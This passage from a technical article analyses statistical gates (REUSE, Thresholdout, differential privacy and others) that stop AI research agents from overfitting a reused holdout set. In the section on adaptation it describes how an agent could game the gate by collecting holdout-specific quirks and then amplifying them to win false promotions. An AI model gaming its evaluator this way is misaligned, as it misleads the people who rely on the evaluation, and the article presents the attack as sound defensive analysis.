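The one-bit ladder can accept about half of the candidates that are exactly as good as the current system, and each of these is a false promotion. Sun and colleagues designed a rule called REUSE to prevent false promotions. If its assumptions hold, then with 95% probability every change it accepts during a run is a real improvement, even though every test uses the same holdout set.

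### Three sources of false promotions

Suppose an agent submits eight candidates in one round, all as good as the current system. If the eight comparisons are independent, the probability that at least one candidate scores higher is over 99%, ignoring ties. Even with a test that passes an equally good candidate only 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false promotion is 34%.

Repeated testing has the same effect. With one such candidate per round for 200 rounds, a 5% test passes ten of them on average, and the chance of no false promotions is about 1 in 29,000. The usual remedy for both problems is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, it sets the false-positive rate of each test at about 0.003%.

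This correction doesn't account for adaptation, the remaining source of false promotions. Sun and colleagues show that an agent could exploit the evaluator's decisions even if it never saw a score. The agent gives each candidate a small real improvement and a random quirk that raises some scores and lowers others, with no effect on population performance. It sizes the improvement so that the candidate passes only if its quirk suits the holdout set. After many promotions, the agent has collected quirks that all suit the holdout set. It then submits a candidate that only strengthens these quirks. The candidate is no better on new data, but it passes unless the evaluator has become much stricter.

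This attack requires graded scores and carefully sized improvements, so an ordinary agent is unlikely to carry it out by accident. But a guarantee that holds for every possible agent has to cover it.

### The paired sign test

In each round, the agent prepares up to $K$ candidates using its own data and the evaluator's past decisions. For pass/fail scores, the evaluator then

1. counts the holdout examples that only the candidate gets right, $n_+$, and those that only the current system gets right, $n_-$;
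2. calculates the probability that $M = n_+ + n_-$ tosses of a fair coin would give at least $n_+$ heads;
3. passes the candidate if this probability is at most $\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is the error allowance for this comparison;
4. promotes the passing candidate with the largest holdout gain, if there is one;
5. tells the agent only which candidate it promoted, or that it promoted none.

The evaluator uses the other half of the allowance to compute a lower bound on the size of the improvement, and does not reveal this bound during the search.

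Step 2 is a sign test. It ignores examples that both systems get right or both get wrong, because these don't help tell the systems apart. On each remaining example, a candidate no better than the current system wins with probability at most one half, so many more wins than losses are evidence of a real improvement. If the two systems disagree on 200 examples, a candidate needs at least 113 wins to pass an ordinary 5% test.

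### Dividing the error budget over decision histories

Like the one-bit ladder, REUSE sets the allowance by counting, but it counts comparisons between systems. Suppose the evaluator has made $p$ promotions before round $t$. Those promotions could have happened in any $p$ of the $t-1$ earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates, so there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. Given the agent's data and random choices, each history determines the current system and the next $K$ candidates without further use of the holdout set. The sign test is therefore valid for every comparison these histories produce, including the ones that actually take place.

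Each comparison gets the allowance

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the error probability for the whole run, here 0.05. To check the total, multiply each allowance by the number of comparisons that receive it, $\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}$. The binomial coefficient and the powers of $K$ cancel, leaving

$$\alpha\sum_{t\ge1}\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\sum_{p=0}^{t-1}\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)} \le \alpha,$$

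because neither series can add up to more than 1. The run can continue indefinitely without exceeding its 5%.

With eight candidates, the allowance in round 1 is $0.05/(2\cdot2\cdot8)$, or 1 in 640. In round 100, after three promotions, it is

$$\frac{0.05}{10{,}100\cdot20\cdot156{,}849\cdot4{,}096} \approx 3.9\times10^{-16}.$$

This is about four trillion times smaller, but the improvement a candidate needs doesn't grow nearly as fast. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

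$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of holdout examples and $d$ is the disagreement rate, the share of examples on which only one of the two systems is right. Candidates well above this threshold almost always pass when the holdout set is large, and candidates well below it almost never do. The table gives results for 2,000 examples and a disagreement rate of 10%:

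| Stage of the search | Candidates per query | Allowance | Wins needed out of 200 | Detectable improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, no promotions | 8 | 0.0016 | 123 | 2.7 points |
| Round 100, three promotions | 8 | $3.9\times10^{-16}$ | 157 | 6.0 points |
| Fourth query, two promotions | 1 | 0.00007 | 129 | 3.2 points |

The last row is for an agent that chooses one candidate using its development data and rarely queries the holdout set. With 10,000 holdout examples, the detectable improvements would be 1.2, 2.7 and 1.4 points.

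A better allocation could not avoid most of this growing strictness. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent that collects quirks can defeat a broad class of threshold rules if their thresholds grow much more slowly than this with the number of promotions. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't cover every pass/fail rule.

### Two hundred rounds on Covertype

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules in their 200-round experiment on the Covertype data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a standard classifier's settings. They ran each rule 30 times at each holdout size. Gains are in percentage points over the starting system, measured on 50,000 separate examples. False promotions are totals for all 30 runs.

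| Promotion rule | Holdout examples | Gain | Promotions per run | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, any gain | 2,000 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| 5% test per candidate | 2,000 | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2,000 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Best of eight, any gain | 10,000 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| 5% test per candidate | 10,000 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
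| Bonferroni-style | 10,000 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

REUSE avoided false promotions without losing final accuracy. The search that accepted any gain was just as accurate in the end, even though 19% of its promotions at the smaller size were false. None of those promotions lowered accuracy by more than 0.9 points, and later improvements offset the losses. Some promotions counted as false may have been tiny real improvements, because even with 50,000 examples, the measured difference between two systems that disagree on 4% of them has a standard error of about 0.09 points.

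REUSE had a large lead over the Bonferroni-style rule at 2,000 examples even though its allocation is often stricter. If REUSE tested eight candidates in every round, its sign test would be stricter than the Bonferroni-style test from round 7 onwards, even without a promotion. In the experiment, the agent first improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it only after it had passed a test on those examples. REUSE counted only these submissions as rounds. In ten further runs with the same settings and 2,000 holdout examples, REUSE averaged 4.3 queries per run.

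Each promotion could therefore combine several changes. The average gain per promotion was about 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 for the rule that accepted any gain, and larger gains are much easier to confirm. Sun and colleagues tested a version without drafts, which checked the candidate with the best development score against the holdout set in every round. It made only 1.0 promotion per run at 2,000 examples, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule. I think most of REUSE's lead comes from the development set, which was ten times the size of the smaller holdout set.

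A few unusually good runs also raise the average for REUSE. Four of its 30 runs at 2,000 examples gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run under any other rule gained more than 7.44. The remaining 26 averaged about 6.5.

Thirty runs without a false promotion are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 10% per run. That is too few runs to confirm the 5% guarantee, which therefore depends on the proof. The guarantee applies to any agent that meets its conditions, but the comparison of final accuracy covers only one classification task, a limited set of settings and a small model.

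REUSE's private lower bounds were much lower than the measured gains. With 2,000 examples, the bounds for each promotion added up to an average certified gain of 0.92 points, while the real gain was 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the starting one raised the certified gain to 3.10 points, because this subtracts only one margin of error instead of one for each promotion.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues reduced the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the screening so that more poor candidates passed. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the current system. Without the holdout test, the agent made six false promotions in ten runs, but final performance did not differ significantly with and without the test.

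### Gates that don't pay for reuse

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes an acceptance rule that can stop testing early. The evaluator starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for every example that only the candidate gets right and by 0.5 for every example that only the current system gets right, and accepts the candidate if the value reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, but a candidate with one loss needs ten. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the expected value never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks.

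This 5% limit applies to each candidate, so a run with 1,600 equally good candidates could have up to 80 false promotions on average. The proof also assumes that each candidate's outcomes form a fair sequence, even if earlier decisions on the same examples shaped the candidate. ZayxShawn acknowledges both points and leaves the effect of reusing examples to experiments. The 5% test in the Covertype table imitates this gate with a fixed sample size, in a search where the agent also saw holdout scores.

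*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate, SGM, that limits the chance of accepting any false improvement over the whole run. SGM can give its $k$th test an error allowance of $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, so the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%. It doesn't correct for possible histories because it assumes that each test uses valid new evidence collected after the candidate is fixed.

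Wu and colleagues show that an evaluator without an unlimited supply of new examples can draw them at random from a fixed pool, with replacement, and draw again for each test. The guarantee then covers accuracy on that pool only. If an agent has fitted its candidates to peculiarities of the pool, SGM can correctly certify an improvement on the pool that doesn't exist in the wider population.

An ImageNet experiment with SGM used a pool of 49,968 images and 25,000 random draws per test. SGM accepted a model that was 11.9 points better than its predecessor. It then rejected a second model that had gained 0.4 points on development data, because the second model won 401 comparisons and lost 405. These two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but they can't establish its error rate.

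An error budget for the whole run can make real improvements hard to detect. Wu and colleagues calculate how often their test would accept a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons when the evaluator can make at most 512. It would accept the candidate 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level the budget allows for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would accept it less than 15% of the time at that stricter level.

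### Weaker promises about reused data

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm. In the main experiments with its gate, TRUST, "serious" means a loss of at least 10 points, and the limit is 30% of accepted changes. TRUST can therefore use its error budget less cautiously than SGM, and it allows more error in later tests as it accepts more changes.

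TRUST corrects for reuse by assuming a limit on its effect. With the main settings, it assumes that a candidate that is 10 points worse will still look at least 8 points worse on average on examples the evaluator has used before. Gao and colleagues don't provide a way to estimate this limit from data, so the evaluator has to guess it. TRUST also tolerates losses below 10 points, so several small losses could add up, a problem known as bio-creep in work on updating medical prediction models.

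*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does count the possible histories. Its gate, VALVE, decides which written skills a coding agent keeps for future tasks. VALVE runs each of 50 validation tasks three times and accepts new skills if the success rate rises by at least 2 points. Counting the histories gives an upper limit on how much an accepted change can lower performance on new tasks.

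With 50 tasks, this limit is loose. For a search with up to 100 proposals, at 95% confidence and with the variance Li and colleagues use in their test-set calculations, their formula allows a first accepted change that only just meets the threshold to lower the success rate by about 12 points. VALVE's certificate therefore limits harm but doesn't establish that each accepted change is an improvement.

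VERSE gives its optimizer richer feedback, and Wang and colleagues bound the gap between validation and test accuracy by how much that feedback reveals. After six rounds on 50 tasks, the accuracy scores alone have about 18 billion possible combinations, so the union bound would give a margin of 52 percentage points. Including the list of fixed and broken tasks would widen it further.

The validation results were still useful for choosing a final version. In 15 of 18 runs, the version with the best validation accuracy did at least as well on test tasks as the last version. In the other three, it was at most 1.6 points worse.

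### Do stricter gates produce better systems?

The experiments allow a rough comparison of final gains with and without a statistical gate, in percentage points:

| Experiment | Looser rule | Gain with looser rule | Gain with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Covertype, 2,000 examples | Best of eight, any gain | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gao and colleagues, average of six settings | Any validation gain | 23.6 | 24.8 |
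| Wu and colleagues, numerical integration | Any gain on eight problems | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| ZayxShawn, 3-billion-parameter model | Any gain on 40 problems | 54 | 74 |
| Li and colleagues, average of 12 runs | Accept every proposal | 0.9 | 14.9 |

The VALVE experiment compared using a check with keeping every proposed skill, so the large difference comes from having any check at all. VALVE's own test is a plain 2-point threshold, which many equally good candidates could pass by luck. The 20-point difference in ZayxShawn's experiment is within the variation between five runs. That search contained one large improvement, and the looser rule sometimes also accepted a harmful change.

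Gates are most useful when real improvements are rare. In ZayxShawn's runs with no large improvement to find, the looser rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. The weakest model lost 4.9 points with the looser rule but stayed at its original level with the gate, which accepted almost nothing. But on Covertype, real gains were common enough to make up for the mistakes.

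A gate that is too strict can stop progress. Gao and colleagues ran two versions of SGM with 200 validation examples, and together they accepted only three changes in 60 runs. TRUST had the highest average gain of the gates tested, but accepting any change that improved the validation score led to a better final system in two of the six settings.

Some of the false promotions that a strict gate prevents are also harmless. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, testing each candidate at the 5% level led to at least one false promotion in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, while SGM reduced this to 0.2% or less. At least 98.7% of the reduction came from runs in which the false promotions had no effect on performance. SGM also missed more useful changes, accepting 5.0 per run in one setting, compared with 5.4 for the simpler test.

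## How does added noise protect a holdout set?

An evaluator can also give the agent a score for every candidate but add a small random error to each score. This noise makes the transcript depend so little on any one holdout example that the agent can't fit its candidates to the holdout set, whereas rounding and yes-or-no replies work by limiting the number of possible transcripts. Differential privacy, which Hardt used to analyse the Shaky Ladder, measures how much the transcript depends on any one example.

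### Differential privacy

Suppose a holdout set has 100 examples and an attacker already knows 99 of the labels. It submits a candidate it knows is right on 80 of them. The exact score, either 80% or 81%, reveals the last label.

Now the evaluator adds Laplace noise with a scale of 10 percentage points. The noise is most likely to be near zero, and values further from zero are exponentially less likely. The reported score has a 30.3% chance of exceeding 85% if the true score is 80%, and a 33.5% chance if it is 81%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.105, or $e^{0.1}$, and no other range of reported scores gives a larger one. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the noisy score can raise the probability of either one to at most 52.5%.

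In general, a mechanism $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(S)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(S')\in E]+\delta$$

for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and for any set $E$ of possible outputs. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio of the probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, give the noise scale for one accuracy score on $n$ examples as $1/(\varepsilon n)$. With 5,000 examples, the same level of privacy needs a scale of only 0.2 points.

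*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* treats short answers and private answers as separate kinds of protection, because neither implies the other. The one-bit ladder's reply is short, but a single example can change it from "not improved" to "improved", which violates the definition of privacy. A noisy score can have many digits and still be private.

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) highlights two properties that make differential privacy suitable for adaptive searches. Anything the agent computes from private answers, including its next candidate, is equally private as long as the agent doesn't consult the holdout set in any other way. Each new answer reduces privacy, but the total loss over a run has a known limit.

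### Why a private search can't overfit much

Treat the whole run as one mechanism that takes in a holdout set and produces a final candidate, and suppose that it is private with $\delta = 0$. The argument then has three steps:

1. Choose one holdout example at random. The probability that the final candidate gets it right is the candidate's expected holdout accuracy.
2. Imagine replacing that example with a new one before the run. Because the run is private, the original probability is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that the imagined run's candidate gets the removed example right.
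3. The removed example had no influence on the imagined run, so it works as new data. The probability of getting it right is the candidate's expected population accuracy.

Expected holdout accuracy is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times expected population accuracy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and every candidate has a population accuracy of 50%, the final holdout accuracy can average at most 55.3%, whatever strategy the agent uses. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) credits this observation to Frank McSherry.

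An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in every score needs more than a limit on the average error. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* gave the first such guarantee, and Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) strengthened it in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* with a thought experiment. They imagine many separate runs, each with its own holdout set, and a "monitor" that picks the worst answer from all of them. If even one run in twenty contained a large error, the monitor would often find one among several dozen runs. But the monitor uses only private transcripts and knowledge of the population, so its choice is also private, and the averaging argument limits the error in the answer it picks.

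The result is called a transfer theorem, because it transfers accuracy from the holdout set to the population. It requires answers that are both private and close to the true holdout scores. Jung and colleagues prove it more simply, by imagining that the evaluator redraws the holdout set after the run:

1. The new set comes from all the sets that could have produced the same transcript, in proportion to their probability given that transcript. This redraw leaves the joint probabilities of data and transcripts unchanged, so the answers are as close to the new set's scores as they were to the old set's.
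2. The answers were already fixed before the redraw. To be reliably close to the scores on a randomly redrawn set, they must be close to the average score over all such sets.
3. A private transcript says little about any one example, so this average must be close to the candidate's population accuracy.

If all the noisy answers are within $\alpha$ of the holdout scores, except with probability $\beta$, then their distance from population accuracy is at most

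$$\alpha+(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+c+2d,$$

except with probability $\beta/c+\delta/d$. The evaluator can choose any positive $c$ and $d$. More noise increases $\alpha$ but reduces $\varepsilon$, so the best amount of noise is a compromise between inaccurate answers and answers that reveal too much.

### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every score uses up privacy even when the agent's own data would have given nearly the same score. Thresholdout, the algorithm proposed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, avoids much of this cost by comparing the two scores first. The evaluator sets a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. It adds Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ to the threshold, then handles each query as follows:

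1. If the budget is zero, it stops answering.
2. It computes the candidate's average score on the visible data and on the holdout set.
3. It adds fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$ to the noisy threshold for this one comparison.
4. If the two scores differ by no more than the result, it returns the visible score and charges nothing.
5. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score plus noise of scale $\sigma$, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

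Here is an example with a threshold of 4 points, a noise scale of 0.2 points and a budget of two:

| Query | Visible score | Holdout score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 81.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 84.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 82.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 83.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 88.1 | 82.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 82.0 | 0 |

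The agent learns from queries 1, 2 and 4 only that its visible score was roughly right. Query 3 shows that the candidate had overfitted the visible data, and the agent gets a corrected score. Without noise in the threshold, an agent could submit a series of slightly different candidates, find exactly where the answer changes, and work out the holdout score from that.

The accompanying theorem shows that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the agent has submitted $B$ candidates that overfit the visible data by more than half that tolerance. The total number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, and $B$ can grow almost as fast as the square of that size.

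The theorem's constants are so large that it requires about 17 million holdout examples for 1,000 queries, ten charges, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence. The paper says the settings in its proof are not meant for direct use.

It also describes a version without noise, SparseValidate, which can report only whether the gap exceeds the threshold. Like the one-bit ladder, this version limits the number of queries and the number of failures the evaluator can report, and its proof counts the possible transcripts. With a threshold of 5 points, about 16,000 examples ensure that every visible score that passes is within 10 points of the true score, over 1,000 queries and up to ten failures. The agent doesn't get a corrected score when a candidate fails, but at realistic sizes the proof for the noiseless check is far stronger than the proof for the noisy one.

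### Ten thousand useless attributes

The same paper tests Thresholdout on synthetic data, with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example has 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier can do better than 50% accuracy on new data.

A simulated analyst measures how strongly each attribute correlates with the label on the training and holdout sets. It keeps an attribute if the two correlations have the same sign and each is at least one standard deviation from zero. It then combines up to $k$ of the kept attributes in a simple vote, choosing those with the strongest training correlations. With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout set, this classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets.

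About 500 of 10,000 useless attributes should pass the filter by luck, and each of these should have a correlation of about 1.5 standard deviations on both sets. Combining them gives an expected score of about 63%, which matches the experiment. This is much like the coin-tossing attack, except that it starts with an ordinary procedure for choosing variables and nobody is trying to cheat.

With Thresholdout, overfitting to the holdout set nearly disappeared across 100 repetitions. The experimenters used a threshold of 0.04 and a noise setting of 0.01, which are much less cautious than the theorem requires, and replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise. The threshold was nearly three times the typical difference between a useless attribute's training and holdout correlations. Thresholdout should therefore have returned the training correlation for most of these attributes, so the holdout set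 could hardly influence which ones the analyst chose. The final classifier still overfitted the training data, but Thresholdout revealed this by returning an accuracy close to 50%.

In another version, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, with their averages shifted up or down by 0.06 standard deviations. The best possible classifier for these data is about 60.6% accurate, which is lower than the accuracy measured on the ordinary holdout set when the data were pure noise. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier, and its reported accuracy stayed close to its accuracy on fresh data. The paper presents these results as curves rather than exact figures.

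The experiment is a clear demonstration, but it has only two stages: choosing attributes and testing the combination. A research agent can adapt hundreds of times and make many changes that no fixed list of attributes could describe.

### Why training accuracy is the wrong comparison

Thresholdout was designed to compare a model's holdout accuracy with its accuracy on a visible training set. This causes a problem for large neural networks, which can get nearly all their training examples right even when they also do well on new data. Bertran and colleagues' final one-bit model for CIFAR-10 had a holdout accuracy of 93.9%. If such a model scores close to 100% on its training images, the gap between the two scores is about 6 points, which exceeds a 4-point threshold. With a budget of ten, Thresholdout would stop after about ten queries like this, even if no candidate had overfitted the holdout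 set.

The evaluator can instead compare the holdout score with a score on a visible development set that the agent doesn't train on. The guarantee still applies because it covers any source of a first estimate, including an additional data set. With 5,000 examples in each set and a model that is 94% accurate, chance differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. A gap of more than 4 points would be strong evidence that the agent had overfitted the development set.

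The agent can then search on its development set as much as it likes, and Thresholdout uses the holdout set to detect when the development scores become misleading. The evaluator can also use a one-sided rule that deducts from the budget only when the development score is too high, since a score that is too low is usually less of a problem. But Thresholdout doesn't help an agent decide whether a half-point gain is real, because an answer that uses none of the budget only repeats the development score the agent already has, which could be wrong by several points.

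### The rate and the constants

The simplest way to avoid reusing a holdout set is sample splitting, which divides the set into $k$ parts and uses each part for one query. Every candidate then meets new data, but each part is small. Bassily and colleagues compare how the number of examples must grow if the evaluator wants every one of $k$ answers within $\alpha$ of the truth. Apart from constants and most logarithms, the requirements are:

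- $\log k/\alpha^2$ for candidates fixed in advance;
- $k/\alpha^2$ for adaptive candidates and exact averages on a reused set, which is also the rate for sample splitting;
- $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$ for adaptive candidates and noisy averages.

Answering a hundred times as many adaptive queries therefore requires about a hundred times as many examples if the answers are exact averages, but only ten times as many if noise is added to them. The earlier result in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* had the same $\sqrt{k}$ but a worse dependence on accuracy, $\alpha^{-2.5}$.

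The advantage in growth rate is a poor guide to how well noise protects a particular holdout set, because the constants for noise are much larger. The next table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, that hold for all queries at once. The noise column comes from Jung and colleagues' formula with the best noise level for each case, and the other columns come from Hoeffding's inequality. "Rounded" means that the evaluator reuses the whole set and rounds each score to the grid that gives the best guarantee.

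| Holdout examples | Queries | Fixed in advance | Sample splitting | Rounded | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 2.8 | 19.5 | 14.7 | 33 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 | over 100 | 50 | 76 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 23 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 25 | 14.7 | 9.6 |

An error bound of 50 points is useless, because an evaluator could meet it by answering 50% to every query. None of the three methods for adaptive candidates gives a useful guarantee for 1,000 queries on 5,000 examples. Noise does best only in the last row, where the holdout set has a million examples.

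For a margin of 10 points, noise starts to beat sample splitting at about 145,000 examples and 310 queries, and rounding at about 310,000 examples and 1,300 queries. Jung and colleagues' result was still a large improvement on earlier proofs, which needed much larger data sets to beat sample splitting.

Better proofs may not lower the error limit for plain Gaussian noise by much. Rogers and colleagues designed an attack that first learns how each of many random attributes correlates with the label, then asks one carefully chosen question. On 5,000 examples and with up to 50,000 queries, the typical error it caused was within a factor of 2.5 of their proven upper limit. For Thresholdout, the gap between the attack's error and the proven limit was much larger and grew with the number of queries. Thresholdout may therefore be considerably safer than anyone has proved, or the researchers may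 have missed a stronger attack.

At 95% confidence, the bound for Thresholdout is never less than about 4.5 times the threshold, however large the holdout set is. With the 4-point threshold from the synthetic experiment, the guaranteed margin is at least about 18 points.

### The barrier near n² queries

The $\sqrt{k}$ rate means that noisy answers become unreliable as the number of queries approaches $n^2$. This is also roughly the limit for efficient algorithms, though the Ladder avoids it by tracking only the best score. Hardt and Ullman proved in 2014 that such a limit exists, and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) brought it close to the $n^2$ queries that added noise can handle. Both proofs use an attacker who knows the population.

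The attack uses a fingerprinting code, a technique developed to trace pirated copies of digital files. The attacker assigns a secret codeword to every possible example and asks questions about the codewords. Encryption lets the evaluator's algorithm read only the codewords of its own examples, so accurate answers gradually reveal which examples it holds. The attacker can then ask a question whose average on those examples differs greatly from its population average.

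The barrier applies to efficient algorithms. Slower ones can answer exponentially many queries, but the running time of Bassily and colleagues' versions grows with the number of possible examples, which for images or text is far too large for any computer.

A single research agent is unlikely to reach the barrier. With 5,000 holdout examples, $n^2$ is 25 million queries, which would take an AutoResearch agent about 240 years at 2,000 experiments a week. The table's guarantees fail after far fewer queries because of their constants. Thresholdout can in principle answer more than $n^2$ queries, because only the charged ones count towards its limit. Google Research describes the permitted number of holdout uses as growing roughly with the square of the number of examples.

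### Guess and Check

Since the worst-case guarantees for noise are so weak, Rogers and colleagues use noise to produce good estimates and a different method to verify them. Their procedure, Guess and Check, randomly divides the data into a guess set and a smaller or larger holdout set, depending on the evaluator's needs. For each query, it

1. uses the guess set to propose a score and a margin of error, for example by adding Gaussian noise or running Thresholdout;
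2. computes the candidate's score on the holdout set;
3. releases the proposed score and margin if the holdout score is close enough to confirm them;
4. otherwise, records a failure and releases a rounded holdout score with the proposed margin, or stops if the holdout set can no longer support that margin.

Confirmed guesses reveal little about the holdout set. As in the one-bit ladder and REUSE, the proof relies on counting possible transcripts, and each failure makes later checks stricter. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the guesses are, but poor guesses lead to more failures and wider margins.

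The experiments measured how many queries, up to 40,000, each method could answer within a chosen margin of error. At a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, Guess and Check with Gaussian noise could answer more queries than sample splitting or rounding when the data set had at least 2,000 examples. The number was roughly a hundred times the best proven limit for Gaussian noise alone. With 8,000 or more examples, using guesses from Thresholdout increased the number nearly a hundredfold again, although the results varied more between runs.

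In a run with 30,000 examples, the evaluator began with a margin of 6 points and multiplied it by 1.4 after each failure, up to a maximum of 17. Only four of 40,000 guesses failed the check, which raised the margin to its maximum. The guaranteed margin was almost always less than twice the largest error that had occurred. For 40,000 candidates fixed in advance, the margin would have been 1.5 points.

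These results depend on how the simulated analyst behaved. Most of its queries were random and ignored the earlier answers. It asked a difficult adaptive question only when the query number was a perfect square, so a run of 40,000 queries included at most 199 of these questions. The experimenters also tuned each method for this pattern. A research agent that uses its log to choose every new candidate is adaptive almost all the time, and could cause many more failed checks. The guarantee would still hold, but the margins could much sooner become too wide to be useful.

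## How should queries be charged when many agents share one holdout set?

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, from company figures, that Anthropic had roughly 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Nothing suggests that these agents share a holdout set, but that many could use one up quickly. With a holdout set of $n = 5{,}000$ examples, 30,000 AutoResearch agents would reach the barrier near $n^2$ queries in three days, while a single agent would take about 240 years.

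An evaluator that serves several agents has to decide what to charge for, how to add up the charges, and which agent gets the next query. It also has to account for which agents see each other's answers, because this sharing can affect the margin of error far more than the number of agents does.

### What to charge for

Charging per submission is easiest, because the evaluator only has to count them. But this method doesn't account for how much each answer reveals, so an exact score would use as much of the query budget as a yes or no.

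The one-bit ladder also charges for reported improvements, by capping their number. Failed submissions don't count toward the cap because they reveal little. When several agents share the cap, however, one agent's tiny improvement uses up a slot that another could have used for a large one. The agents would do better to combine several changes before submitting, as Sun and colleagues' agent did when it refined its drafts on development data.

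The evaluator can also charge each query by its privacy loss, the $\varepsilon$ in the definition of differential privacy. This lets it charge more for a precise score than for a rough one and track different kinds of answers in one budget, but every answer needs noise.

### Adding up privacy losses

Composition theorems give the total privacy loss from several answers about the same data. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) starts from basic composition, under which the losses add up. If each of $k$ answers is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private, together they are $(k\varepsilon,k\delta)$-private.

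This is usually too pessimistic. The noise makes some answers point towards the true data set and others away from it, so the losses partly cancel. Advanced composition takes this into account and limits the total loss to

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1),$$

with a total failure allowance of $k\delta+\delta'$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the first term dominates and the total grows as $\sqrt{k}$.

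Concentrated differential privacy describes the loss with a different number, $\rho$. For an accuracy score on $n$ examples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, $\rho$ is $1/(2n^2\sigma^2)$. The evaluator adds up the $\rho$ values and converts the total to an ordinary $\varepsilon$ only at the end, using

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Suppose the evaluator releases 1,000 scores on 5,000 examples, with noise of one percentage point and a total $\delta$ of one in a million. Each score has a $\rho$ of 0.0002, which makes 0.2 in all. The three methods give very different totals for the same answers:

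| Method | Total $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | 129 |
| Advanced composition | 41 |
| Concentrated differential privacy | 3.5 |

Basic and advanced composition do so badly here because they start from a separate $\varepsilon$ for every score. Each $\varepsilon$ has to be large enough to cover a rare, unusually large privacy loss, so the total allows for a thousand rare events instead of one. Luo and colleagues, who use a closely related method called Rényi differential privacy, explain that combining $k$ equally noisy Gaussian answers makes them "k times less private" under the traditional method, but only $\sqrt{k}$ times under Rényi.

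Better accounting doesn't remove the need for data. The margin of error in Jung and colleagues' transfer theorem includes $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee when the total $\varepsilon$ is 3.5. With 50,000 examples and the same noise, the total would be 0.33, which still adds about 40 percentage points to the margin.

### Why a no costs almost nothing

The sparse vector technique answers a long series of questions about whether a score reaches a threshold, and charges only when the answer is yes. Thresholdout is an application of it. The evaluator chooses a threshold and a charge $\varepsilon$, then

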